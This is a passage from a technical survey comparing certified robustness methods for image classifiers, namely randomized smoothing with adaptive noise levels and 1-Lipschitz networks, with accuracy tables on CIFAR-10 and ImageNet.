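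Alfarra and colleagues, who proposed one of these methods, later added a memory that stores the certified ball around each image the system has seen. Any later image inside that ball gets the same label. The labels then depend on the order in which images arrive, and two devices with separate memories can disagree. Súkeník and colleagues also point out that the memory makes the radius formula irrelevant. A system could classify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with almost no noise, assign each a radius of 4 or 5, and probably never produce conflicting certificates, because the test images are so far apart.

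### How slowly σ may vary

A small change in σ would be harmless in low dimension, but on images it can change the label. As in the earlier ball example, noisy copies of an image all lie at nearly the same distance from it, about 13.9 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and 12.5 at σ = 0.225. A base classifier that returns class A beyond a distance of 13.4 and class B closer in would therefore return A on more than 99% of the copies at σ = 0.25 and B on nearly all of those at σ = 0.225.

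Súkeník and colleagues calculated how close the noise levels at two points must be for a certificate to link the points. The table gives the smallest permitted ratio of the lower σ to the higher when the image being certified uses the higher σ.

| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

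These limits apply when the two points coincide, and the noise levels must be even closer when the points are apart. Smoothing papers use noise levels that differ by factors of two, so a classifier can't usefully switch between them inside a certified ball unless the certificate uses more than p_A. The permitted relative variation in σ across a dataset shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

They also designed a rule that stays within these limits. It raises σ for images that are far from their 20 nearest training images, and the logarithm of σ can change by at most r per unit of ℓ2 distance. To certify a radius, the program takes the highest and lowest σ the rule allows at each distance and checks that class B cannot become the predicted class in either case. They used r = 0.01 in their main tests, so two images must be at least 69 apart for σ to double, which is more than the distance of 55 between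 an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image.

This rule had no clear effect on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 78.0% at a base σ of 0.25, compared with 79.2% for constant noise, and 67.3% at 0.50, compared with 67.4%. Certified accuracy improved at the small noise levels, mainly because the curve dropped to zero less abruptly, but got worse at 0.50. Numerical problems prevented the method's application to ImageNet.

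### Trying several noise levels in turn

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses a cascade of ordinary smoothed classifiers. The cascade starts with the classifier with the largest σ and accepts its answer if the top class's share of the votes exceeds a threshold, set to one half. Otherwise it tries the next smaller σ. The cascade is practical because a single diffusion denoiser works at all the noise levels.

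The certificate covers both attacks that change the answer at the level where the cascade stopped and attacks that make an earlier level that abstained accept a wrong class. Suppose that at σ = 1.00 an image gets 40% of its votes for cat and 30% for dog, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.50, where cat gets 90%. The radius at that level is 0.50 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64. But a perturbation of length 1.00 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52 could give dog a majority at the first level, so the certified radius is 0.52.

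In its main example, the cascade with a fine-tuned denoiser raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%. However, later levels cannot correct a confident wrong answer from the noisiest classifier. The cascade also stops at the largest σ that gives a majority, which may not be the σ with the largest radius. For example, a 55% majority at σ = 1.00 gives a radius of 0.13, whereas a 99% majority at σ = 0.25 would give 0.58.

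### Two noisy looks at the same image

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, adapt the classifier's input instead of the total amount of noise. They return to differential privacy, the basis of the first smoothing certificates, because it allows computations in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

1. Add noise of standard deviation σ₁ to the image.
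2. Use a network to turn this noisy image into a mask, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise.
4. Combine the two noisy images so that the remaining noise is as small as possible, and classify the result.

The certificate depends on how easily someone could tell the original image from the perturbed one using the noisy outputs. With one noisy image, a perturbation of length r shifts the noise distribution by r/σ standard deviations. With two, the shifts combine to √((r/σ₁)² + (r/σ₂)²), even if the second image depends on the first. An attacker can influence the mask only through the first noisy image, whose shift is already in the total, and the second shift is at most r/σ₂ whatever the mask is. If 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² = 1/σ², the two noisy images together give the same certified radius as one image with noise σ. Lyu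 and colleagues set both σ₁ and σ₂ to √2·σ.

The mask helps against ℓ∞ attacks because it reduces their ℓ2 length. A change of ε to every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, but after masking the length is at most ε‖w‖, where w is the list of weights. The noise in the second look can therefore be multiplied by ‖w‖/√d on every pixel, including those the mask keeps. Suppose the object fills a ninth of the image and the mask removes everything else. With σ = 0.50, the first look has noise of 0.71 and the second has 0.24, and combining them gives noise of 0.22 on the object. The mask gives no such gain against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can put the entire perturbation in the pixels the mask keeps.

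Each run of the four steps produces one label. The program counts the labels over many runs and computes a single confidence limit on p_A, as in ordinary smoothing, so the error probability does not have to be divided. Lyu and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of error per image, 50 times the usual 0.1%, and used 50,000 samples. Certification took about 26 seconds per image, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

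They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images placed near the edge of larger background photographs. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent.

| Image width | Ordinary, σ = 0.50 | Adaptive, σ = 0.50 | Ordinary, σ = 1.00 | Adaptive, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 63.6 | 64.0 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| 48 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 42.5 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| 96 | 56.6 | 69.8 | 33.8 | 56.3 |

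The largest gain in the paper is 15 points over the best competing method, which had 41.3% at width 96 and σ = 1.00. Ordinary smoothing was 22.5 points behind. The benchmark suits the method because the background is irrelevant by design. Each figure also comes from only 200 test images. The rows have different radii, since for the same votes and σ, the ℓ∞ radius at width 96 is a third of that at width 32.

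A more natural test was to classify whether the mouth was slightly open in face photographs from the CelebA dataset. Clean accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0% at σ = 0.25 and from 83.3% to 91.0% at σ = 1.00. Certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 (about 1/255) rose more, from 45.0% to 79.3% with σ = 0.50.

The gains nearly vanish on ordinary ImageNet images. Clean accuracy changed from 66.5% to 65.7% at σ = 0.25, from 57.2% to 57.4% at 0.50 and from 43.6% to 44.5% at 1.00. The largest reported gain in certified accuracy was 1.6 points, from 48.9% to 50.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001. The mask can probably remove less when the classifier needs evidence from most of the photograph to choose among a thousand classes. The method therefore avoids some of the noise that the 2020 proofs require, but only on tasks where a small part of the image is enough to classify it.

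### Certifying the choice of σ

The dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues lets σ vary between images but requires it to stay constant around each one. If every input within R_σ of x gets the same σ, the system behaves like a classifier with fixed noise in that region, and the 2019 theorem applies. If that theorem gives a radius R_c, the system's answer is guaranteed not to change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Sun and colleagues say their method avoids the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found because it uses a different proof. The simpler explanation is that those limits concern changes in σ inside the certified ball, where this method keeps σ constant.

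They obtain R_σ by treating the choice of σ as another classification problem and smoothing it. On CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Add noise with a fixed σ of 1.00 to copies of the image. A network called the variance estimator votes for 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 as the noise level to use.
2. Compute the radius R_σ within which this vote cannot change, allowing an error probability of α/2.
3. Add fresh noise at the chosen level, classify the copies, and compute R_c, again with an error probability of α/2.
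4. Return the class and the smaller radius.

The certificate can be wrong only if at least one of the two radii is too large, so its error probability is at most α/2 + α/2 = α, even if the two errors are correlated. Halving α reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies, σ = 1.00 and 99% of the votes for one class, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certified each training image at every candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies, and rewarded each choice in proportion to the exponential of the radius it gave. They added consistency regularization to make the estimator's vote more stable, which increases R_σ. On ImageNet, computing the training labels took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with the estimator takes 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The cascade averages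 20.2 seconds but takes 42 seconds when it has to try all three noise levels.

### What dual smoothing gains and loses

Sun and colleagues emphasize relative improvements over the cascade. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The fixed-noise rows use a pretrained classifier without fine-tuning, whereas the last two rows are for methods that fine-tune the denoiser or the classifier.

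| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Cascade | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The relative gain is 15.6% at radius 0.5, or 6.1 percentage points, and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or 5.7 points. At radius 1 it is 15.7%, or about 3.5 points if the cascade's accuracy there is midway between its values at 0.75 and 1.25. Clean accuracy, however, is 6 points lower than the cascade's.

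On ImageNet, the estimator chose between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Cascade | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Here the relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Clean accuracy is 1 point lower than the cascade's, and certified accuracy at radius 2 is 8.2 points lower. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images, so a difference of 1 point means little.

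A fixed σ of 0.50 does better than dual smoothing in every column of both tables up to the largest radius the fixed σ can certify, even without the fine-tuning that dual smoothing received. Dual smoothing can certify images beyond that radius. On ImageNet, it certifies 17.0% of images at radius 2 with 74.0% clean accuracy, while a fixed σ of 1.00 certifies 24.0% with 56.0% clean accuracy. The fixed σ = 0.50 model certifies no images at radius 2, partly because the test used only 10,000 noisy copies per image.

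A perfect estimator with a large enough R_σ would match or exceed the best-σ curve at every radius, since it would find a σ that certifies an image whenever one exists. On CIFAR-10 this would mean at least 86.6% clean accuracy, but the method reaches 68.3% with the same pretrained classifier. Most of the difference probably comes from the estimator, which has to choose a σ for every image under noise of 1.00. If it abstains or picks too much noise, the system can fail on an image it would have classified correctly at σ = 0.25.

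Fewer choices can therefore work better. Adding 0.75 to the original three levels lowered accuracy at every radius. With only 0.25 and 0.50 as options, and noise of 0.50 for the estimator, clean accuracy rises to 78.4%, 5 points higher than with a fixed σ of 0.50. Certified accuracy falls by 1 to 3 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. The two-level version is the clearest evidence that choosing σ per image can reduce the accuracy cost of smoothing at small radii.

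The same certificate allows a different classifier for each σ, since only one of them is used within R_σ of an image. Sun and colleagues suggest extending this to deterministic methods by having a smoothed network choose which of several certified networks classifies each image. The guarantee would then be probabilistic, because the choice of network would depend on sampling.

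## What Lipschitz networks lose, 2018 to 2026

A Lipschitz network has no noise level to choose, but it loses accuracy because its scores change slowly, which makes it hard to separate similar classes by a wide margin. Larger networks and more training data have recovered much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the loss on ImageNet is still large.

### The certificate

Let F(x) be the scores that a network gives an image x, one for each class. The network's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ in the ℓ2 norm for every image x and perturbation δ. The margin M is the highest score minus the second highest.

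Suppose class A has the highest score and class B the second highest. The difference F_A − F_B is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in A's place, −1 in B's place and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so a perturbation δ changes the difference by at most √2·L‖δ‖. B cannot overtake A until that change reaches M, which gives the certified radius

R = M/(√2·L).

The other classes start further behind, so the same radius covers them.

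For example, a network with L = 1 scores an image 2.1 for cat and 1.4 for dog, with every other class lower. The margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.495. In the worst case, a perturbation of that length lowers the cat score and raises the dog score by 0.35 each, so both are 1.75. With L = 1, the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 require margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41.

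A large margin M certifies a large radius only if L is small, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies both M and L by ten. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network around one CIFAR-10 image, and it fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified the same image at a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

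### Why the layers have to be orthogonal

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so in practice researchers multiply the constants of its layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the bound is about a million and the certified radius is about a million times too small. Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*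 that, in general, each layer stretches most in one direction, and these directions usually do not line up from layer to layer.

Dividing each layer by its own constant does not help. In the example, each pair of layers would then shrink its input to a quarter of its size, and ten pairs would shrink the margins by the same factor of a million. Prach and Lampert note that this is why rescaling a network after training gives poor results.

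An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves the length of every vector. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product bound is exact. The activation functions between the layers must preserve length too. ReLU does not, because it replaces negative numbers with zero, so Lipschitz networks commonly use a function that sorts numbers in pairs, larger first.

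Even then, the certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the nearest image the network classifies differently. The margin may fall at the maximum rate near the original image and then level off, or the direction of steepest descent may change.

### Any decision boundary, but not any margin

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting how fast a network's scores change does not limit what it can classify. Any ordinary network g has a finite Lipschitz constant L. The network g/L is 1-Lipschitz and gives every image the same label as g, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

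They also proved that essentially any two-class decision boundary has a 1-Lipschitz score function whose sign gives the class. One example is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, because moving an image by some distance cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than that. This function's certificate is also exact. If the two classes are some minimum distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz network with zero error exists.

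Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images, so the Lipschitz constraint did not stop it from fitting arbitrary labels.

Existing theory does not fully cover the networks in use. According to Brau and colleagues, the standard proof that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function uses ℓ∞ constraints on the weights and does not directly apply to ℓ2 constraints. Later work proved a similar result for residual networks with ReLU, but only for a single output score. Whether it holds for networks with many class scores is an open question.

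The Lipschitz constraint limits the margin. If two images of different classes are an ℓ2 distance D apart, their margins can add up to at most √2·D in a 1-Lipschitz network. At D = 1, each can have a margin of 0.71. Standard softmax then gives the correct class a probability of 67% against its rival, and training cannot raise both images above that.

### Training for larger margins gives up hard images

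Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have a poor reputation partly because they are trained with unmodified cross-entropy, the usual loss, which keeps falling as the correct class becomes more probable. Multiplying the scores by a constant inside the loss lets an image with a margin of 0.71 reach a probability near 1, so training can concentrate on the images the network still misclassifies. With a suitable constant, their small network of 0.4 million weights reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

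When the multiplier is small, the loss is nearly linear in the margin, so widening the margin of an easy image reduces the loss about as much as correcting a wrong one. As the multiplier approaches zero, training maximizes the average margin. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can have an error close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap.

A toy example with twenty images on a line shows how a margin target lowers accuracy. Ten images of class B are at position 0, nine of class A are at 2, and one hard image of class A is at −0.2. The score |x| + c, where c is a constant, is 1-Lipschitz. A positive score means class A, and the certified radius is the absolute value of the score.

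| c | Images labelled correctly | Certified at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| −0.3 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Lowering c from −0.1 to −0.3 certifies the ten B images but mislabels the hard one. Any certified classifier has this tradeoff, because the hard image is only 0.2 from the B images and no method can certify both at a radius of 0.25.

Photographs of different classes are usually much further apart than this. Béthune and colleagues cite work finding that CIFAR-10's classes do not overlap. The conflict in real networks probably arises because a rule that works on new images has to rely on a few features, such as ear shape, and a cat and a dog can be close in those features even when their pixels differ a lot. A network that memorizes random labels can use every pixel difference.

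In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) measured the tradeoff on CIFAR-10 by training one 18-layer residual architecture at different values of L, which has the same effect as changing the multiplier in the loss. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its last column is the share of images still classified correctly under a strong set of attacks at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
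|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| Unconstrained | 93.0 | – | 0.3 |

Going from L = 1 to L = 4 improves every column, so the common default of L = 1 with an unmodified loss gives lower accuracy than necessary. Beyond L = 4, clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. At L = 128 the certificates are nearly useless, although attacks at more than three times the certification radius still fail on a third of the images. Clean accuracy at L = 128 is also 4.4 points below the unconstrained network's.

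Chiron and colleagues' method adjusts L during training until the network's stated confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. It settled at L ≈ 35, with 86.6% clean and 34.5% certified accuracy. Requiring the correct class to lead by a fixed extra amount during training lowered clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy to 63.1%. Confidence can therefore match accuracy at several points on the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy, but this does not remove the tradeoff.

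Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training image a large margin. This is compatible with Béthune and colleagues' result, which is about fitting labels, not margins. Lai and colleagues found that an earlier loss, which rewarded wider margins without limit, could let that reward dominate training. Their replacement reduces the reward for images that already have a large margin, so that training uses the limited capacity for the rest.

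### Seven architectures on CIFAR-10

Researchers have kept layers 1-Lipschitz, or close to it, in several ways.

- **Cayley layers (2021)** compute an orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ from a matrix A whose transpose is −A.
- **SOC (2021)** uses the matrix exponential of such an A, cut off after a finite number of terms. The cut-off can leave the layer slightly outside the constraint.
- **AOL (2022)**, from Prach and Lampert, divides each column of an ordinary weight matrix P by a number computed from PᵀP, which guarantees a constant of at most 1. The result is exactly orthogonal only if the columns of P are perpendicular. Training tends towards such matrices because others shrink the scores.
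- **SLL (2023)** applies a similar rescaling to a residual layer, which adds its input to its output, with the activation function built in.
- **LiResNet**, introduced in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), uses linear residual blocks. It leaves the weights free, estimates each block's constant and penalizes the product in the loss.
- **BRONet (2025)**, from Lai and colleagues, uses W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest alone. It is exactly orthogonal and needs no repeated approximation.
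- **LipNeXt (2026)**, from Hu and colleagues, changes its orthogonal matrices only by small rotations during training, so they stay orthogonal. It has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. They therefore shift a quarter of the channels by one position and let orthogonal matrices mix the channels.

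The next table gives Hu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 without extra training data, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
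| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The large LipNeXt has 10 points higher clean accuracy than Cayley and 11 to 12 points higher certified accuracy at every radius. The gap in clean accuracy to the undefended residual network, which reaches 95.5%, shrank from about 21 points to 10.5.

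AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 5.7 points above the large LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. At that radius, AOL certifies 68% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 51% for LipNeXt. AOL's certified accuracy overtakes LipNeXt's at a radius of about 0.32. Its lead probably comes from its training loss rather than its layers, since Prach and Lampert added a multiplier to the loss that favours large radii over clean accuracy. LiResNet and BRONet gained 9 to 10 points of clean accuracy over AOL and lost about 6 points of certified accuracy at 108/255, so part of the progress in clean accuracy came from giving up certified accuracy at larger radii. Their certified accuracy at 36/255 improved along with their clean accuracy.

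### More data and larger networks

LipNeXt's larger version has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 2.6 points lower. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the network learns margins on the 50,000 training images that do not carry over to new ones. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set reduces the problem.

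| Network, with generated images | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers | 68 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| SOC layers | 83 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| SLL layers | 83 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

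For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, the generated images add 3 points of clean accuracy, 6 points at 36/255 and nearly 12 at 108/255. All the networks in the table beat AOL at 108/255 and have at least 14 points more clean accuracy, so much of the earlier tradeoff came from a shortage of data. This agrees with experiments by Béthune and colleagues, where a larger multiplier in the loss raised the accuracy a network could reach but required more training images to reach it.

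The first four rows also show that the choice of layer matters little. Lai and colleagues trained all four networks, and their clean accuracies differ by less than 2 points. A larger network, a newer training procedure and more data raised the clean accuracy of the 2021 Cayley layers by 12 points and their certified accuracy at 108/255 by 22 points.

Hu and colleagues report 92.7% clean accuracy for the largest LipNeXt, only 2.8 points below the undefended residual network, though that network was trained without generated images. Doubling the size of LipNeXt raised its clean accuracy by 4.5 points, a large jump given that certified accuracy at the two larger radii rose by less than 1 point.

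Closing the remaining gap with more data would probably take a much larger training set. Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's finding that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the training set's size, by about 5% for each doubling.

### ImageNet

The table gives the ImageNet results, in per cent, that Hu and colleagues list for models trained separately for each radius. A dash means they list no result.

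| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

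The largest LipNeXt has clean accuracy 20.5 points below the undefended network's 77.5% when trained for radius 36/255, and 36.5 points below when trained for radius 1. Its clean accuracy at radius 1 is more than twice LiResNet's.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, measured against an improved LiResNet at 38.3%. BRONet with generated images reaches 40.7%, which reduces the lead to 0.5 points, and LipNeXt is 23 times as large. LipNeXt used no generated images here, so it might gain from them as BRONet did. Its 4.7-point advantage in clean accuracy is clearer.

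The evidence that Lipschitz networks keep improving with size comes mostly from tests on 400 ImageNet classes, with certification at radius 1. Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers added only 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of certified accuracy.

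Each time widening doubled the number of parameters, clean accuracy on the subset rose 2 to 3 points. On all thousand classes, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 0.8 points at radius 1. The gains may be flattening at this size, but a single doubling is weak evidence.

Accuracy also depends on the number of classes. At radius 1, the same billion-parameter architecture had 51.7% clean accuracy and 30.0% certified accuracy on 400 classes, compared with 40.2% and 21.1% on all thousand. With more classes, an incorrect class is more likely to score close to the correct one, and the certificate depends on the closest incorrect class. An undefended network would also lose some accuracy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint.

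### Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

Randomized smoothing also limits how fast a score can change. If class A receives a share p of the noisy copies of an image, the 2019 proof shows that its share after a perturbation δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) therefore falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ and, by symmetry, rises by at most the same amount. This makes it a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the image for any base classifier.

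Brau and colleagues use this to recover the 2019 radius. A perturbation δ can change the transformed scores of A and B by at most ‖δ‖/σ each, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. Dividing the original gap by 2/σ gives the radius.

The divisor contains 2 here, instead of the √2 used for a Lipschitz network, because the bound applies to each score separately. A Lipschitz network's bound applies to all the scores together, so two scores cannot both change at the maximum rate at once.

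The limit on margins also applies to randomized smoothing. Suppose there are only two classes, σ = 0.50, and two images of different classes are at distance 1. The transformed score of class A can differ between them by at most 1/0.50 = 2. If the classifier treats the images symmetrically, the correct class can receive at most Φ(1) = 84% of the votes on each, so the certified radius is at most 0.5, half the distance between the images.

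Randomized smoothing limits how fast the score can change by averaging over noise rather than through the architecture, and the limit depends on the noise level σ. The transformed score can change by up to 4 per unit of distance at σ = 0.25 and by up to 1 at σ = 1.00. Lowering σ allows steeper changes between similar classes but also lowers the maximum certified radius, which is 3.8σ with 100,000 samples. In a Lipschitz network, the multiplier in the loss influences the size of the margins, and the architecture sets no such maximum on the radius.

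## Smoothing and Lipschitz networks at the same ℓ2 radii

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks both certify ℓ2 balls, so comparing them should only require equal radii. Papers on both methods report ImageNet results at radius 1, but they use different radii on CIFAR-10, so the comparison there needs bounds or interpolation.

### ImageNet

Each row of the table gives the clean and certified accuracies of a single model. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the source gives no result. The 2019 rows come from Cohen and colleagues, the denoised rows from Carlini and colleagues, and the last two from Hu and colleagues.

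| Model | Clean | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 smoothing, ResNet-50, σ = 0.25 | 67 | – | 49 | 0 |
| 2019 smoothing, ResNet-50, σ = 0.50 | 57 | – | 46 | 37 |
| Denoised smoothing, BEiT-L, σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | – | 71.1 | 0 |
| Denoised smoothing, BEiT-L, σ = 0.50 | 77.1 | – | 67.8 | 54.3 |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 |

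The 2019 ResNet-50 with σ = 0.50 has 16 points more clean accuracy than LipNeXt and almost 15 points more certified accuracy at radius 1. Denoised smoothing leads LipNeXt by 36 points in clean accuracy and 32 points in certified accuracy at the same radius. The 2019 model with σ = 1.00 is also ahead of LipNeXt, with 44% clean accuracy and 26% certified accuracy at radius 1.5.

Smoothing also has higher certified accuracy at 36/255, the radius that Lipschitz papers usually use. Certified accuracy can't fall as the radius shrinks, so the 2019 model with σ = 0.25 must certify at least 49% of its test images at that radius. LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, and its clean accuracy is 10 points lower.

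### CIFAR-10

Reading the Lipschitz result at 108/255 as if it were a result at 0.5 would flatter the Lipschitz network, since 108/255 is only 0.42.

| Model | Extra images | Clean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 smoothing, σ = 0.12 | none | 83 | – | 60 | – | – | 0 |
| 2019 smoothing, σ = 0.25 | none | 77 | – | 61 | – | – | 42 |
| Denoised, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, σ = 0.25 | none | 85.9 | – | – | – | – | 63.8 |
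| Denoised, fine-tuned ViT, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet | 91.2 | – | – | – | – | 65.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | – | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | – | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |

LipNeXt does better than 2019 smoothing at small radii. At 0.14, linear interpolation between the reported radii gives the σ = 0.12 smoothing model about 70% certified accuracy. LipNeXt without extra images reaches 73.2% and has slightly higher clean accuracy. At 0.28, the σ = 0.25 model and LipNeXt both certify about 59%, but LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 8 points higher. At 0.42, smoothing leads by about 48% to 43%. With generated images, LipNeXt certifies 68.6% at 0.28, more than the 61% that the σ = 0.25 model certifies at the smaller radius of 0.25, so this comparison needs no interpolation.

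Denoised smoothing reverses most of this. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet uses only CIFAR-10 images, and its clean accuracy is within one percentage point of the corresponding LipNeXt's. It certifies 63.8% of images at radius 0.5, so it must certify at least that many at 0.42 and 0.28, where LipNeXt certifies 43.3% and 58.8%.

When both models use extra images, the denoised ViT's certified accuracy is at least 9.7 points higher than LipNeXt's at a radius of 0.42. At 0.14, the ViT's interpolated accuracy is about 84%, compared with 81.7% for LipNeXt, but the interpolation could be wrong by a few points, so either model could be ahead. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher. The denoised models also use more noise than a radius of 0.14 requires, and a smaller σ would probably raise their accuracy there.

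### How fair the comparison is

The 2019 ResNet-50 was tested on 500 images, and its leads over LipNeXt at radius 1 are about seven times the resulting standard error, so they can't be due to the choice of images.

The best-σ curve isn't a problem here because no row combines two models. The smoothing and Lipschitz results both use a model chosen for each radius, and Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. A single 2019 smoothing model, with σ = 0.50, matches the clean accuracy of the LipNeXt trained for 36/255 and has higher certified accuracy than both LipNeXt models at their own radii.

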